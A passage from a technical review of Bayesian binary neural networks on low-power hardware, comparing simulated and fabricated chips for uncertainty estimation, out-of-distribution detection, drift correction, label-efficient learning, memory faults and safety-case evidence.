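The expected calibration error was 0.21 on the corrected chip and 0.25 in software, so the hardware did not appear to worsen calibration, but the values are hard to interpret because their units are unclear. Katti and colleagues' formula gives the error as a fraction, so 0.21 would mean that confidence and accuracy differ by 21 percentage points on average. A network with 92% accuracy would have to be severely underconfident to have an error that large. If the figures are percentages instead, the calibration is nearly perfect.

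For OOD detection, the study ranked CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs by mutual information. The AUROC on the simulated chip closely matched that of the software network, with or without output correction, but the study shows the values only as curves. It gives the single binary network an AUROC of 0.5 by definition and does not test that network's softmax confidence as a detector. The Bayesian network's aleatoric score separated correct predictions from wrong ones no better than the single network's score did.

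### Drift towards one half

The conductance of phase-change memory falls over time as the material relaxes. Katti and colleagues model it as

G(t) = G(20 s) · (t / 20 s)^(−ν)

where t is the time since programming and ν depends on the conductance. At 8 microsiemens, ν is about 0.06. A weight stored at that level starts with z = 1 and a 0.84 probability of being +1. If the noise stays the same, the probability falls to 0.73 after a day and to 0.68 after 10⁷ seconds, which is 116 days.

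Drift therefore looks like growing epistemic uncertainty, because it moves every probability towards one half and makes the sampled networks disagree more on all inputs, including familiar ones. Without correction, accuracy fell to 20% in a little over a day and to 10%, the level of random guessing, in about 12 days. The AUROC for unfamiliar photographs fell to nearly 0.5. The calibration error also dropped sharply, because a classifier that guesses among ten classes with 10% confidence is well calibrated.

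Shortening the noise pulse as the weights fade compensates for the drift by restoring the ratio between noise and weights. The chip calculates the new pulse length from the time since programming and a single exponent of 0.06, so it must track that time but needs no test images. In the simulation, this restored accuracy and both uncertainty scores for the full 10⁷ seconds. A single exponent is enough because a probability close to 0, 0.5 or 1 changes little when its conductance drifts. However, the simulator and the correction use the same drift model, and real devices may age differently.

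Drift also affects the projected power efficiency. Katti and colleagues project 2.2 times the power efficiency of an equivalent chip with static random-access memory (SRAM), the usual on-chip memory, when the noise pulse is eight times as long as the weight pulse. Reading two noise rows at once halves the length of the noise pulse and raises the ratio to 3.7. The ratio reaches its highest value, 5.6, only after 10⁷ seconds, when drift correction has halved the noise pulse again.

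Nearly all of the energy saving comes from reading the memory. Dividing power by throughput gives about 9.6 picojoules per operation for reading SRAM and 3.9 for reading phase-change memory in the slowest mode, while the digital circuits use about one picojoule in both designs. The pseudorandom generator takes up only 6% of the SRAM core's area, so on these figures generating random signs uses few of the core's resources. Katti and colleagues describe Bayes2IMC as two to eight times slower than SRAM, which matches the number of clock cycles per read. The SRAM core's clock is also about twice as fast, so it performs 4 to 17 times as many operations per second.

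### Random masks and scales in magnetic memory

In Monte Carlo dropout only the masks are random, so the amount of hardware it needs depends on how many random generators the masks require. An earlier design, SpinDrop, used one magnetic tunnel junction per crossbar row as a random switch. A convolutional layer with 256 input channels and 3 × 3 filters therefore needs 9 · 256 = 2,304 generators.

SpinDrop also treats images inconsistently. Its switches draw a new mask at each position as a filter slides across the image. Neighbouring positions overlap, so the same pixel can be present at one position and missing at the next. *Spatial-SpinDrop* (Ahmed, Danouchi and colleagues, 2023) solves both problems by dropping whole feature maps. A feature map is the grid of values that one filter produces. Each map has one generator, and a circuit holds the generator's output while the filter crosses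 the image. The layer then needs 256 generators, and their combined power falls from 51.8 to 5.8 milliwatts.

Dropping whole feature maps is a coarse intervention. When Ahmed and colleagues did this before every convolutional layer of a VGG network, accuracy fell to 75% because the early layers have few maps. When they did it only near the output, accuracy was 90.34%, about the same as for a single binary network.

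*Scale-Dropout* (Ahmed, Danouchi and colleagues, 2023) presents a second design, which reduces the number of generators to one for the whole network. Many binary networks multiply the sum from each unit or filter by a trained scale, which makes up for some of the precision lost to one-bit weights. Scale-Dropout randomly replaces all the scales in a layer with 1, without directly changing the signs or activations. Suppose a unit's sum is 12, its scale is 0.8, and after normalisation the unit returns +1 only if the scaled sum exceeds 10. The scaled sum is 9.6, so the unit returns −1, but if the scale is replaced with 1, the sum stays at 12 and the unit returns +1. Because the network computes its layers one after another, a single generator can supply a random bit for each.

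A network with five layers of one bit each has only 2⁵ = 32 possible versions, so ten samples will usually include repeats. The design reached 91.52% accuracy with ResNet-18, compared with 91.5% for the single binary network it builds on.

Both designs take a low percentile of each class's outputs across the samples, and flag the image as OOD if the highest of these values is below 0.90 in Spatial-SpinDrop or 0.95 in Scale-Dropout. An image whose most probable class gets 0.85 in every sample is therefore flagged even though the samples agree. Ahmed and colleagues write that they focus on aleatoric uncertainty in *Spatial-SpinDrop*, but they describe the uncertainty as epistemic in *Scale-Dropout*, which uses nearly the same rule. In both designs, the rule detects a mixture of the two.

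The networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of images that each detector flagged.

| Design and network | House numbers | STL10 photographs | CIFAR-10 with uniform noise | Clean CIFAR-10 (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial-SpinDrop, ResNet-18, final features | 83.0% | 64.4% | 81.7% | |
| Spatial-SpinDrop, ResNet-18, last two convolutional layers | 99.98% | 97.4% | 92.3% | |
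| Spatial-SpinDrop, ResNet-20 | 99.0% | 99.8% | 87.9% | |
| Spatial-SpinDrop, VGG | 99.8% | 100% | 78.9% | |
| Scale-Dropout, ResNet-18 | 91.5% | 78.6% | 77.8% | 22.5% |
| Scale-Dropout, ResNet-20 | 100% | 99.8% | 93.6% | 59.0% |
| Scale-Dropout, VGG | 98.0% | 85.2% | 88.7% | 22.6% |

Every network flagged at least 95% of the pure-noise images. The ResNet-20 detector also caught every house number, but it flagged 59% of the ordinary test photographs too (last column). Treating each detector's yes-or-no answer as its score gives an AUROC on house numbers of 0.71 for ResNet-20 and 0.85 for ResNet-18, even though ResNet-18 caught fewer of them. Spatial-SpinDrop reports no false-alarm rate, so its results do not show whether its detectors could tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

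Nine of the ten STL10 classes also occur in CIFAR-10, so most STL10 images show familiar objects, though they come from a different source. A detector that flags all of them, as the VGG network did, may be rejecting many images that the classifier could have classified correctly.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested Scale-Dropout on 15 common kinds of image damage, such as blur and fog. The VGG network flagged 87% of the damaged images on average, but only 58% after a preprocessing step gave them the same colour statistics as clean CIFAR-10 images. The same step reduced the classification error from 83% to 50%. Much of the detection therefore relied on a simple shift in pixel values, which a device could measure without sampling any networks.

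In another test, on CIFAR-10 images rotated by up to 90 degrees, Scale-Dropout's predictions had higher entropy than those of an ensemble of five networks. The paper counts this as better uncertainty estimation, but higher entropy alone does not mean better out-of-distribution detection. The ensemble was also slightly more accurate.

The energy figures also come from simulation. For ten passes of LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, Ahmed and colleagues estimate 0.68 microjoules per image with Spatial-SpinDrop and 0.18 with Scale-Dropout. The Spatial-SpinDrop paper claims a saving of up to 94.11 times over a conventional reconfigurable chip, but the least efficient alternative in its comparison uses 46 microjoules, or 68 times as much. For a VGG network on CIFAR-10, the Scale-Dropout estimate is 0.29 microjoules, 1.6 times its estimate for LeNet-5. VGG is far larger than LeNet-5, so the two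 estimates may use different assumptions.

### A fabricated memristor network

The clearest laboratory evidence comes from *Bringing uncertainty quantification to the extreme-edge with memristor-based Bayesian neural networks* (Bonnet, Hirtzlin and colleagues, 2023), although its network's weights are not binary. The paper reports on chips built with hafnium-oxide memristors, devices whose resistance depends on a thin conducting filament. The network classifies heartbeats from electrocardiograms as healthy or as one of eight arrhythmias. It has 32 inputs, 16 hidden units, 9 outputs and only 656 connections.

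Bonnet and colleagues gave each weight a normal distribution and sampled from it by writing to memristors. They set the target conductance, and the random write error supplied the variation. Because of the device physics, the size of this error depends on the target, with more spread at low conductance, whereas training may call for any combination of mean and spread. They represented each weight as the difference between the conductances of two memristors, which allows more combinations. They also added a penalty to the training loss, the "technological loss", that keeps each distribution within the range the devices can produce.

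Researchers wrote 50 sampled networks to 75 chips and ran 1,000 test heartbeats through all 50 networks. The device draws no random numbers at prediction time, because it runs every heartbeat through the same 50 networks.

The test also included an arrhythmia that was absent from the training data. Bonnet and colleagues used disagreement among the 50 networks as an epistemic score, which exceeded 0.5 for 98% of the unfamiliar heartbeats and 3% of the familiar ones. Its AUROC was 0.99 with all 50 networks and 0.96 with ten. The aleatoric score, based on average entropy, was much worse at identifying the unknown arrhythmia because it was high for almost all unfamiliar and misclassified heartbeats but also for 38% of the correctly classified ones.

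The chips classified 75% of the familiar heartbeats correctly, while the same kind of network averaged 79% in software. Bonnet and colleagues chose a dataset with many ambiguous cases, which partly explains the low accuracy.

The AUROC of 0.99 comes from one trained network and one held-out arrhythmia. When they simulated the same hardware with ten separately trained networks, the average was 0.92 and the best was 0.96, so the measured result may have been lucky. The single network used for comparison is again assigned an AUROC of 0.5 by definition. In simulation, it had very low entropy on almost every input, which suggests its confidence would have been a poor detector, but they do not report an AUROC for it.

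The chips performed all the multiplications and additions. Software computed the activation functions, and the analogue-to-digital converters were on a separate circuit board. Bonnet and colleagues therefore used published figures for industrial chips to estimate that a complete system would consume 0.7 to 2.5 nanojoules per heartbeat, compared with a measured 170 microjoules on a microcontroller.

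### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Storing separate networks makes the system more tolerant of faulty devices. Each of the 50 networks has its own writing errors, which add to the intended variation instead of shifting all the samples together. Bonnet and colleagues attribute the system's resistance to drift to this property, since the conductances only have to represent a distribution, not be exact. In Bayes2IMC, one stored parameter serves every sample, so an error in it biases all of them.

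Binary weights would greatly reduce the memory needed for the storage approach, which would not require noisy devices. A computer could draw ten networks from the trained posterior once and store them as ten bits per weight in ordinary memory. That is twice the five bits that Bayes2IMC needs for λ, but it avoids the noise plane, drift in the probabilities and random numbers at prediction time. However, K would be fixed, and a device that keeps learning would have to redraw the networks. None of the hardware papers compares its design with this alternative.

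Designs that draw new random bits depend on the quality of their generators. Manufacturing differences can make a magnetic switch drop a layer's scales too often or too rarely. Ahmed and colleagues simulated deviations of up to 10% and found that accuracy changed by less than 0.3 percentage points, but they did not repeat the OOD tests. Accuracy is a weak check on OOD detection, which can fail while accuracy remains stable, as in the bit-width study by Borras and colleagues.

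The shape of the noise is a smaller concern. *Analog Bayesian neural networks are insensitive to the shape of the weight* (2025) notes that noise in real devices is often hard to adjust or far from normal, and argues in its title that the shape matters little. Binary weights simplify the problem further because only the probability of +1 matters. If the noise is not normal, a designer can obtain the same probabilities by replacing Φ with the noise's measured cumulative distribution.

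| Design | Source of variation | Evidence | OOD test | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes2IMC | Probability for each binary weight | Simulated from measured device noise | CIFAR-100, AUROC close to software | 1.9 to 4.8 picojoules per operation, projected |
| Spatial-SpinDrop | Dropped feature maps, fixed signs | Simulated | Six image sets, 64% to 100% flagged, no false-alarm rate | 0.68 microjoules per digit, simulated |
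| Scale-Dropout | Switched scales, fixed signs | Simulated | Six image sets, 78% to 100% flagged, 23% to 59% false alarms | 0.18 microjoules per digit, simulated |
| Bonnet and colleagues | Normal distribution for each weight, 50 stored networks | Measured on fabricated chips | One unseen arrhythmia, AUROC 0.99 | 0.7 to 2.5 nanojoules per heartbeat, estimated |

The tasks differ too much in size to rank the designs by their energy figures. The heartbeat network has 656 weights, and the Bayes2IMC network has 14 million.

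### Chips from 2025 and 2026

*Bayesian Neural Networks with Ferroelectric Memory Field-Effect Transistors (FeMFETs)*, a thesis notice from the French research organisation CEA, uses the term "Bayesian electronics" for hardware that computes with the randomness of its own devices. Querlioz and Vianello, who also worked on the heartbeat chips, reviewed the field in *Bayesian electronics for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2025). *A Unified Memory Perspective for Probabilistic Trustworthy AI* (2026) cites that review along with a magnetic-memory chip for Bayesian networks and an implantable arrhythmia detector that draws 350 picowatts.

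Recent designs focus on richer weight distributions and on generating random numbers with less energy. *A 65 nm Multi-Modal Bayesian Inference Engine with 16.3 fJ/Sample Calibration-Free GRNG* (2026) describes a fabricated chip for screening skin lesions at home. Its weights follow mixtures of normal distributions, which can have several peaks, and each random number takes 16.3 femtojoules. The paper reports that the mixtures represent an unbalanced set of lesion images better and make predictions more reliable. *A 185 TOPS/W/mm2 Bayesian Inference Engine with 640 aJ Write-Free FeFET GRNG* (2026) presents a design for aerial search and rescue, with a ferroelectric random-number generator rated at 0.64 femtojoules.

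*Spintronic Bayesian Hardware Driven by Stochastic Magnetic Domain Wall Dynamics* (2025) describes hardware that gets its randomness from the movement of the boundary between two magnetic regions. The researchers trained a network with Gaussian weights in software, mapped the device's distributions onto it and obtained a calibration curve close to ideal.

*Uncertainty-triggered wake-up enables energy-efficient, error-resilient edge AI with memristor front ends* (2026) describes a small fabricated circuit with 16 memristor arrays that performs Bayesian inference without a neural network and wakes a larger system when its result is uncertain. No fabricated chip from these two years appears to store a probability for each binary weight, so evidence for such posteriors in hardware still comes from simulations like that of Bayes2IMC.

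## Use in operation: alarms, label requests and safety evidence

An uncertainty score affects what a device does only once someone has chosen a threshold and a response. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) lists three possible responses: deferring to a human operator, switching to a safe fallback and requesting more information. A device that keeps learning can also ask a person for the correct label. Whether these responses are worthwhile depends on how often the score triggers false alarms.

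### Alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is OOD, and a detector flags 95% of OOD inputs and 5% of familiar ones. Among 100,000 inputs, 100 are OOD, and 95 of those raise an alarm. The other 99,900 inputs raise 4,995 false alarms, so only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, are real. A camera that classifies one image per second would raise about three false alarms a minute. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% while the detector still flagged 95% of OOD inputs.

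On a benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and OOD images, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real, which hides the problem. *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that AUROC can look too optimistic when OOD inputs are rare, and prefers the area under the precision-recall curve in that case. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that trigger an alarm. Precision depends on how common OOD inputs are, so this measure helps only if the test set contains them at a realistic rate.

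AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, so it cannot be used to choose one. Suppose one detector scores 90% of OOD inputs above every familiar input and the remaining 10% below every familiar input. Another scores all OOD inputs above 90% of the familiar ones and below the other 10%. Both have an AUROC of 0.90. On the 100,000 inputs, the first can catch 90 of the 100 OOD inputs with no false alarms, while the second must raise at least 9,990 false alarms to catch any.

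Surveillance video provides a real but rather extreme example of frequent false alarms, although the detectors are neither binary nor Bayesian. In *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026), thresholds that caught 90% of anomalous frames produced a median of 31,931 false alarms per hour, or 89% of all frames at ten frames per second. Even when the training and test footage came from the same dataset, the median was 26,406.

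An alternative is to report the false-alarm rate at a fixed detection rate, usually 95%. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) did this for nine kinds of anomaly in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. For all but one, the detector with the best AUROC also had the lowest false-alarm rate. Setting a threshold this way requires examples of the anomalies. A designer who has only familiar images can instead set the threshold at the score that 0.1% of them exceed, but won't know what share of OOD inputs it would catch. Estimating this threshold also takes many images, since only one in 1,000 scores above it. If the device keeps learning, its scores change and the threshold may need to be reset.

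The right threshold also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. If each false alarm in the first example counts as 1 and each missed OOD input as 50, the detector's mistakes total 4,995 + 5 · 50 = 5,245. A device with no detector would miss all 100 OOD inputs, for a lower total of 5,000. If a miss counts as 100, the totals are 5,495 with the detector and 10,000 without it, and the detector is clearly worth having.

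A device that abstains when uncertain aims instead to make fewer errors on the inputs it answers. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting material properties, evaluated detectors on both OOD detection and abstention. Their average AUROC for OOD detection was close to chance, yet abstaining on the inputs with the highest scores typically reduced prediction error more than abstaining at random. A poor OOD detector can therefore still be useful for abstention.

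### Label requests in BiMU

Cottart and colleagues designed BiMU partly so that a device could choose which images a person should label. For each image, the device draws K networks and computes the variation ratio. If the ratio reaches a fixed threshold, the device requests the label and updates its weights. Otherwise it discards the image. With K = 10 and a threshold of 0.3, the device requests a label when at least three networks predict a class other than the most common one.

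Cottart and colleagues first tested the rule on a stream of 10,549 animal photographs in 20 classes, which ranged in size from 62 photographs of pandas to 1,997 of butterflies. A linear classifier on fixed VGG19 features processed each photograph once. It reached 84.46% accuracy with labels for 11% of the stream, 87.12% with labels for 18%, and 86.28% when it was trained on every label.

Fewer labels can give higher accuracy here because the stream and the test set have different class proportions. The ten rarest classes make up about 10% of the stream but half of the test images. Training on the whole stream therefore uses mostly common animals, whereas choosing labels by variation ratio shifts the updates towards rare ones. With 11% of the labels, this raised accuracy on the rare classes by 41 percentage points compared with choosing labels at random. The full-label baseline would have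 been a fairer comparison if its training had given the rare classes more weight, which is easy once all the labels are known.

For the second stream, OpenLORIS-Object, Cottart and colleagues removed 50% to 80% of the rarer classes' training images and used 8,192 features per image. The table shows how accuracy varied with the threshold at K = 10.

| Threshold | Share of labels requested | Accuracy | Standard deviation over five runs |
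|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold, all labels | 100% | 87.76% | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 3.97% | 90.91% | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 3.10% | 88.70% | 1.94 |
| 0.5 | 1.37% | 79.27% | 4.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.42% | 44.02% | 32.02 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 5.26% | 0.00 |

The headline result uses 3.1% of the labels, a 32-fold reduction, but beats full training by only half a standard deviation. The result with 4% of the labels is more convincing. Two sampled networks were nearly enough, reaching 89.30% accuracy with 3.3% of the labels.

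The last row shows that if the same score were used as an alarm, the absence of alarms would not be evidence that the classifier worked. At a threshold of 0.8, the device never requested a label and so never learned, and its accuracy stayed at one in 19, the level of guessing. The untrained network was wrong about nearly every image, but its samples never disagreed enough to reach the threshold.

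Label requests did respond to changes in the stream. On average, 46% of them came in the first quarter of a task and 13% in the last. However, the number of requests was a poor guide to how much the network still had to learn. Accuracy on the final task was only 42% three quarters of the way through, then rose to 94% in the last quarter, which accounted for 12% of the task's requests.

### Keeping to a labelling budget

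A fixed threshold does not tell a designer in advance how many labels the device will request. Cottart and colleagues therefore tried a threshold that adjusts itself:

τ = B + sign(q − B) · |q − B|^γ

Here B is the target share of labels, q is the share requested so far, and γ sets how strongly the threshold reacts. The device rounds τ to a multiple of 1/K and keeps it between 0 and 1.

With a target of 3% and γ = 0.01, the device requested exactly 3.00% of labels but reached only 73.90% accuracy. It requested a label for roughly every 33rd image, almost regardless of how much the networks disagreed. Under the formula, if q is 0.01 percentage points above the target, τ rounds to 0.9, which ten networks reach only if they all vote for different classes. If q is below the target by the same amount, τ is 0 and the device requests the next label whatever the votes.

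With γ = 0.5, accuracy rose to 90.79%, but the device requested 3.96% of labels, a third more than the target. A fixed threshold of 0.1 gave almost the same figures, and the formula keeps τ at that value most of the time. With the same γ and a target of 0.5%, the device requested 3.34% of labels. The overshoot practically disappeared at a target of 5%, where the device requested 5.01% of labels and reached 90.87% accuracy.

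### Useful disagreement and hazard detection

Disagreement can be useful for detecting unfamiliar classes even when it is a poor way to choose which images to label. BayesBiNN detected the held-out class of OpenLORIS about as well as BiMU did, but on both label-request streams it reached lower accuracy when it chose the images to label than when they were chosen at random. Cottart and colleagues attribute this to predictions that depend mostly on the latest images, which makes the network uncertain in general rather than about the specific images it should learn from.

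BiMU's success at choosing which images to have labelled is likewise weak evidence that it would detect hazards. Every image in these experiments belonged to a class the network was learning, and performance was measured as accuracy at the end of the stream. A device that fails to request labels for nine of ten scorpions can still learn from the tenth, but an alarm that misses nine of ten hazards is close to useless. Cottart and colleagues do not report what share of the rare images triggered a request. The correct label also arrived immediately, whereas a person in the field might take hours to supply it or be unable to identify the image.

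### Costs on a microcontroller

Label requests save computation only if updating the weights takes much longer than running the sampled networks. Cottart and colleagues measured both on an STM32 microcontroller running at 216 MHz, using one layer with 512 inputs and 16 outputs. With BiMU, a forward pass took 0.72 milliseconds and an update took 14.0 milliseconds. A forward pass with the straight-through estimator, which draws no random weights, took 0.31 milliseconds.

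The classifier for OpenLORIS has 19 times as many weights, so they multiplied the times by 19 to get 13.7 and 266 milliseconds. With K = 2 and updates on 3.3% of images, the average time per image is

2 · (13.7 + 0.033 · 266) ≈ 45 milliseconds

compared with 559 if the device updates on every image. By the same formula, K = 10 with 3.1% of labels would take about 219 milliseconds, which limits the device to four or five images per second.

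These projections exclude energy use and leave out VGG19, a far larger network that must process each image before the classifier can run. Cottart and colleagues compare the less resource-intensive version's 89.30% accuracy with 90.98% for full training, but the latter figure matches their result for rescaled features and no added imbalance. Full training reached 87.76% on the stream that gave 89.30%.

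A single binary network could also skip most updates. If it updated on 3.3% of images, the measured times imply that it would take about 8 milliseconds per image, less than a fifth of BiMU's 45. BiMU would therefore be slower, and the reason to use it is that it selects better images for updates, as Cottart and colleagues found.

### Changes that no unlabelled score can detect

If a factory tightens its standards so that parts with small scratches count as defective, a classifier trained under the old standard will pass many parts it should now reject. Its sampled networks will still agree as often as before, because the parts look the same.

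While the weights stay fixed, any score that a device computes without labels depends only on the input and on random draws, so if the distribution of the inputs doesn't change, neither does that of the scores. More samples or a better posterior would not change this. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states that, without labels, one can detect only changes that also affect the inputs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirmed this in two applications. When only the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, every monitoring measure that used no labels stayed exactly the same.

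*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the missing labels with estimates of the model's errors and calibrates a threshold to limit false alarms. In its experiments, this method detected several kinds of harmful change. However, a fixed estimator that works from the inputs cannot detect a harmful change that leaves the inputs looking the same.

The remedy is to label some randomly chosen images, whether or not the networks disagree on them. Suppose a device's error rate doubles from 10% to 20%. The expected number of errors in 200 such images would rise from 20 to 40, a difference of almost five standard deviations. A device that classifies one image per second and sends a random one in 1,000 to a person would collect 200 labels in a little over two days. Labels requested because the networks disagree are a poor substitute, since they come from the hardest images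 and miss those that the device now misclassifies with high confidence.

With labels, Cottart and colleagues can compute "VR-True", the share of sampled networks that predict the wrong class. Unlike the ordinary variation ratio, it rises when all the networks predict the same wrong class.

### Adversarial inputs

An attacker can also exploit the same blind spot. In fraud detection, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes evasion attacks that change the pattern of fraud but keep the distribution of inputs the same, so detectors that work without labels cannot detect the change. It also describes poisoning attacks, which corrupt what a model learns and are hard to spot when labels arrive late. A device that learns from its own data stream is exposed to both kinds of attack.

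Cottart and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty estimates may become unreliable under adversarial conditions, and recommend human oversight where safety matters. The training of a Bayesian binary network does not prevent an attacker who has a copy of it from searching for inputs on which the sampled networks agree on a wrong answer. An attacker could also use up the operator's time or the labelling budget by sending many inputs on which the networks disagree.

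### Memory faults

Radiation, heat and low supply voltage can flip bits in a device's memory. Ghavami, Shahidzadeh and colleagues (*ZOBNN*, 2024) simulated these faults in two binary image classifiers by flipping each stored bit with a fixed probability, and averaged the accuracy over 500 repetitions. They cite measurements of about one flipped bit in 100,000 for on-chip memory at a reduced voltage of 0.7 volts, and up to one in 500 for main memory that is hot and rarely refreshed.

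Flipping one bit in 10,000 cut the CIFAR-10 accuracy of two binary classifiers, from 93% to below 48% in one and from 89% to 34% in the other. Full-precision versions of these networks did no better than guessing. Most of the damage to the binary networks came from parameters kept at full precision, such as those in the normalisation and last layers. The binary weights took up most of the memory but caused the smallest loss of accuracy. A flipped bit only switches a binary weight between −1 and +1, but it can change a 32-bit floating-point number from 0.5 to about 10³⁸.

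Ghavami and colleagues therefore stored the remaining numbers as 16-bit integers within a limited range. At the same fault rate, the two classifiers stayed above 78% and 58%, with no increase in running time.

They did not test Bayesian networks or uncertainty scores, so the effects described here are inferred from the format of λ. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit λ turns 0.5 into about 10³⁸, so a weight that should be uncertain always takes the same sign. The same fault turns 3 into practically zero, so a nearly certain weight becomes random. Each drawn weight is still −1 or +1, which limits the damage to any one prediction. But the first kind of fault gives the weight the same sign in all K networks, so comparing them will not reveal it. BiMU could not repair it either, because both the data gradient and the pull to the prior vanish at such a large λ. Storing λ as a small integer,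 as Bayes2IMC does with five bits in software, would rule out the extreme values.

### Proofs about binary networks

Uncertainty scores are estimates, but for small binary networks one can also prove how the output responds to changes in the input. A unit with binary inputs and weights returns 1 exactly when enough of its inputs match its weights. One can express this condition in logic, and so write the whole network as a single formula. A satisfiability solver then either finds an input that meets given conditions or proves that none exists.

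Suppose a unit returns 1 if at least two of three conditions hold: the first input is 1, the second is 0 and the third is 1. The input (1, 0, 1) meets all three. Changing any one bit leaves two conditions satisfied, so the output is still 1, but changing any two bits turns it to 0. The unit is therefore robust around this input up to a distance of one bit but not two. Of the seven inputs within two bits, including the original, three give the wrong output. Checking whether such inputs exist is a satisfiability problem, and counting them is called model counting.

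Real networks have too many inputs to list. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) count them approximately by adding random constraints, each of which rules out about half of the remaining solutions. If ten constraints leave 50 solutions, the estimate is 50 · 2¹⁰ = 51,200. With their settings, the estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count.

Yang and colleagues built a solver and a counter that handle binary units directly, and used separate, formally verified programs to check the results. On a benchmark of 960 robustness questions, 125 had no solution, meaning that no nearby input changed the output. They obtained checked proofs for 124 of these, and checked counts for 827 of the 960. The best earlier methods achieved 62% of the proofs and 4% of the counts. The checking also exposed a bug in their solver that had led to incorrect deductions.

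The other 835 questions each had at least one nearby input that changed the output, so counting these inputs is more informative than a yes or no. However, the distance is the number of changed bits, which may have little to do with how similar two images look to a person. The proofs also cover only inputs close to particular test inputs, so they do not show how a network responds to unfamiliar inputs.

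These verification methods apply to one fixed binary network. They could cover a Bayesian binary network if the device stored its K sampled networks instead of drawing new ones. A single formula could then encode all K networks and test whether any input near a given image makes them agree on a wrong class, a failure that a disagreement score cannot detect. With K = 10, the formula would have ten times as many units as the formula for one network, and every update to the weights would invalidate the proof.

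### Fault diagnosis in gears

Sahoo, Wang and Blaabjerg (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence for Gear Fault Diagnosis in Motor Drives*, come closer to an actual use, though with normally distributed weights. They trained a Bayesian neural network to distinguish healthy gears from gears with a missing or chipped tooth, using data they recorded from a laboratory gearbox with interchangeable damaged gears. As in the memristor experiment with heartbeats, the test also included a class that was absent from training, here an off-centre gear.

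The network's uncertainty rose sharply on the new fault, while two ordinary networks gave conflicting diagnoses. Sahoo and colleagues then added three more faults to the training data one at a time, and after each addition the network identified the new fault correctly. They recommend that a person intervene before the diagnosis is final. This is sensible in a factory, where an engineer can open the gearbox and supply the missing label.

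The study gives no alarm threshold, AUROC or false-alarm rate, so it does not show how often an engineer would open a healthy gearbox. False alarms could be frequent, because ordinary changes in load also shift the sensor readings, and an unfamiliar load might raise the uncertainty as much as an unfamiliar fault.

### Field evidence and what a safety case would need

A limited search of research preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no field trial of a Bayesian binary network. Such a search would miss commercial products, certification records and incident reports, so one may still be in use. Bayesian neural networks in general seem to be at an early stage of deployment. *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass* (2025) claims the first complete demonstration of training and running them on embedded systems with limited resources, and does not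 describe its networks as binary. *A 185 TOPS/W/mm2 Bayesian Inference Engine with 640 aJ Write-Free FeFET GRNG* attributes their limited adoption in commercial edge devices to the computation and memory that sampling requires.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The safety case for a device that relies on a Bayesian binary network to flag unreliable predictions would have to start from the hazards of that setting and how often they occur. Testing the network on pictures of clothing can't replace testing it on hazards such as fog on the lens or an unknown heart rhythm.

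Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 5% of hazards requires testing it on 59 independent hazards with no misses. If 1 input in 1,000 is hazardous, someone has to examine about 59,000 inputs to find 59 hazards. Showing with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 independent familiar inputs with no alarms. Successive video frames are not independent, so 59 frames from the same snowstorm provide little more evidence than one frame.

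An alarm prevents harm only if it leads to an effective response, so the safety argument would also have to cover the operator's response time and the safety of the fallback. People would have to label randomly chosen images throughout the device's life to find changes that the score cannot reveal. Tests that inject faults into the stored λ values and the random-number generator would have to measure detection as well as accuracy.

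Continued learning is the hardest part to justify because each update produces an untested network. A manufacturer could fix the weights before release, but the device would then lose the adaptation that BiMU was designed for. Alternatively, the device could keep the last approved weights and a set of familiar and hazardous examples. After each batch of updates, it could rerun the tests and restore the approved weights if detection or accuracy fell below a set limit.
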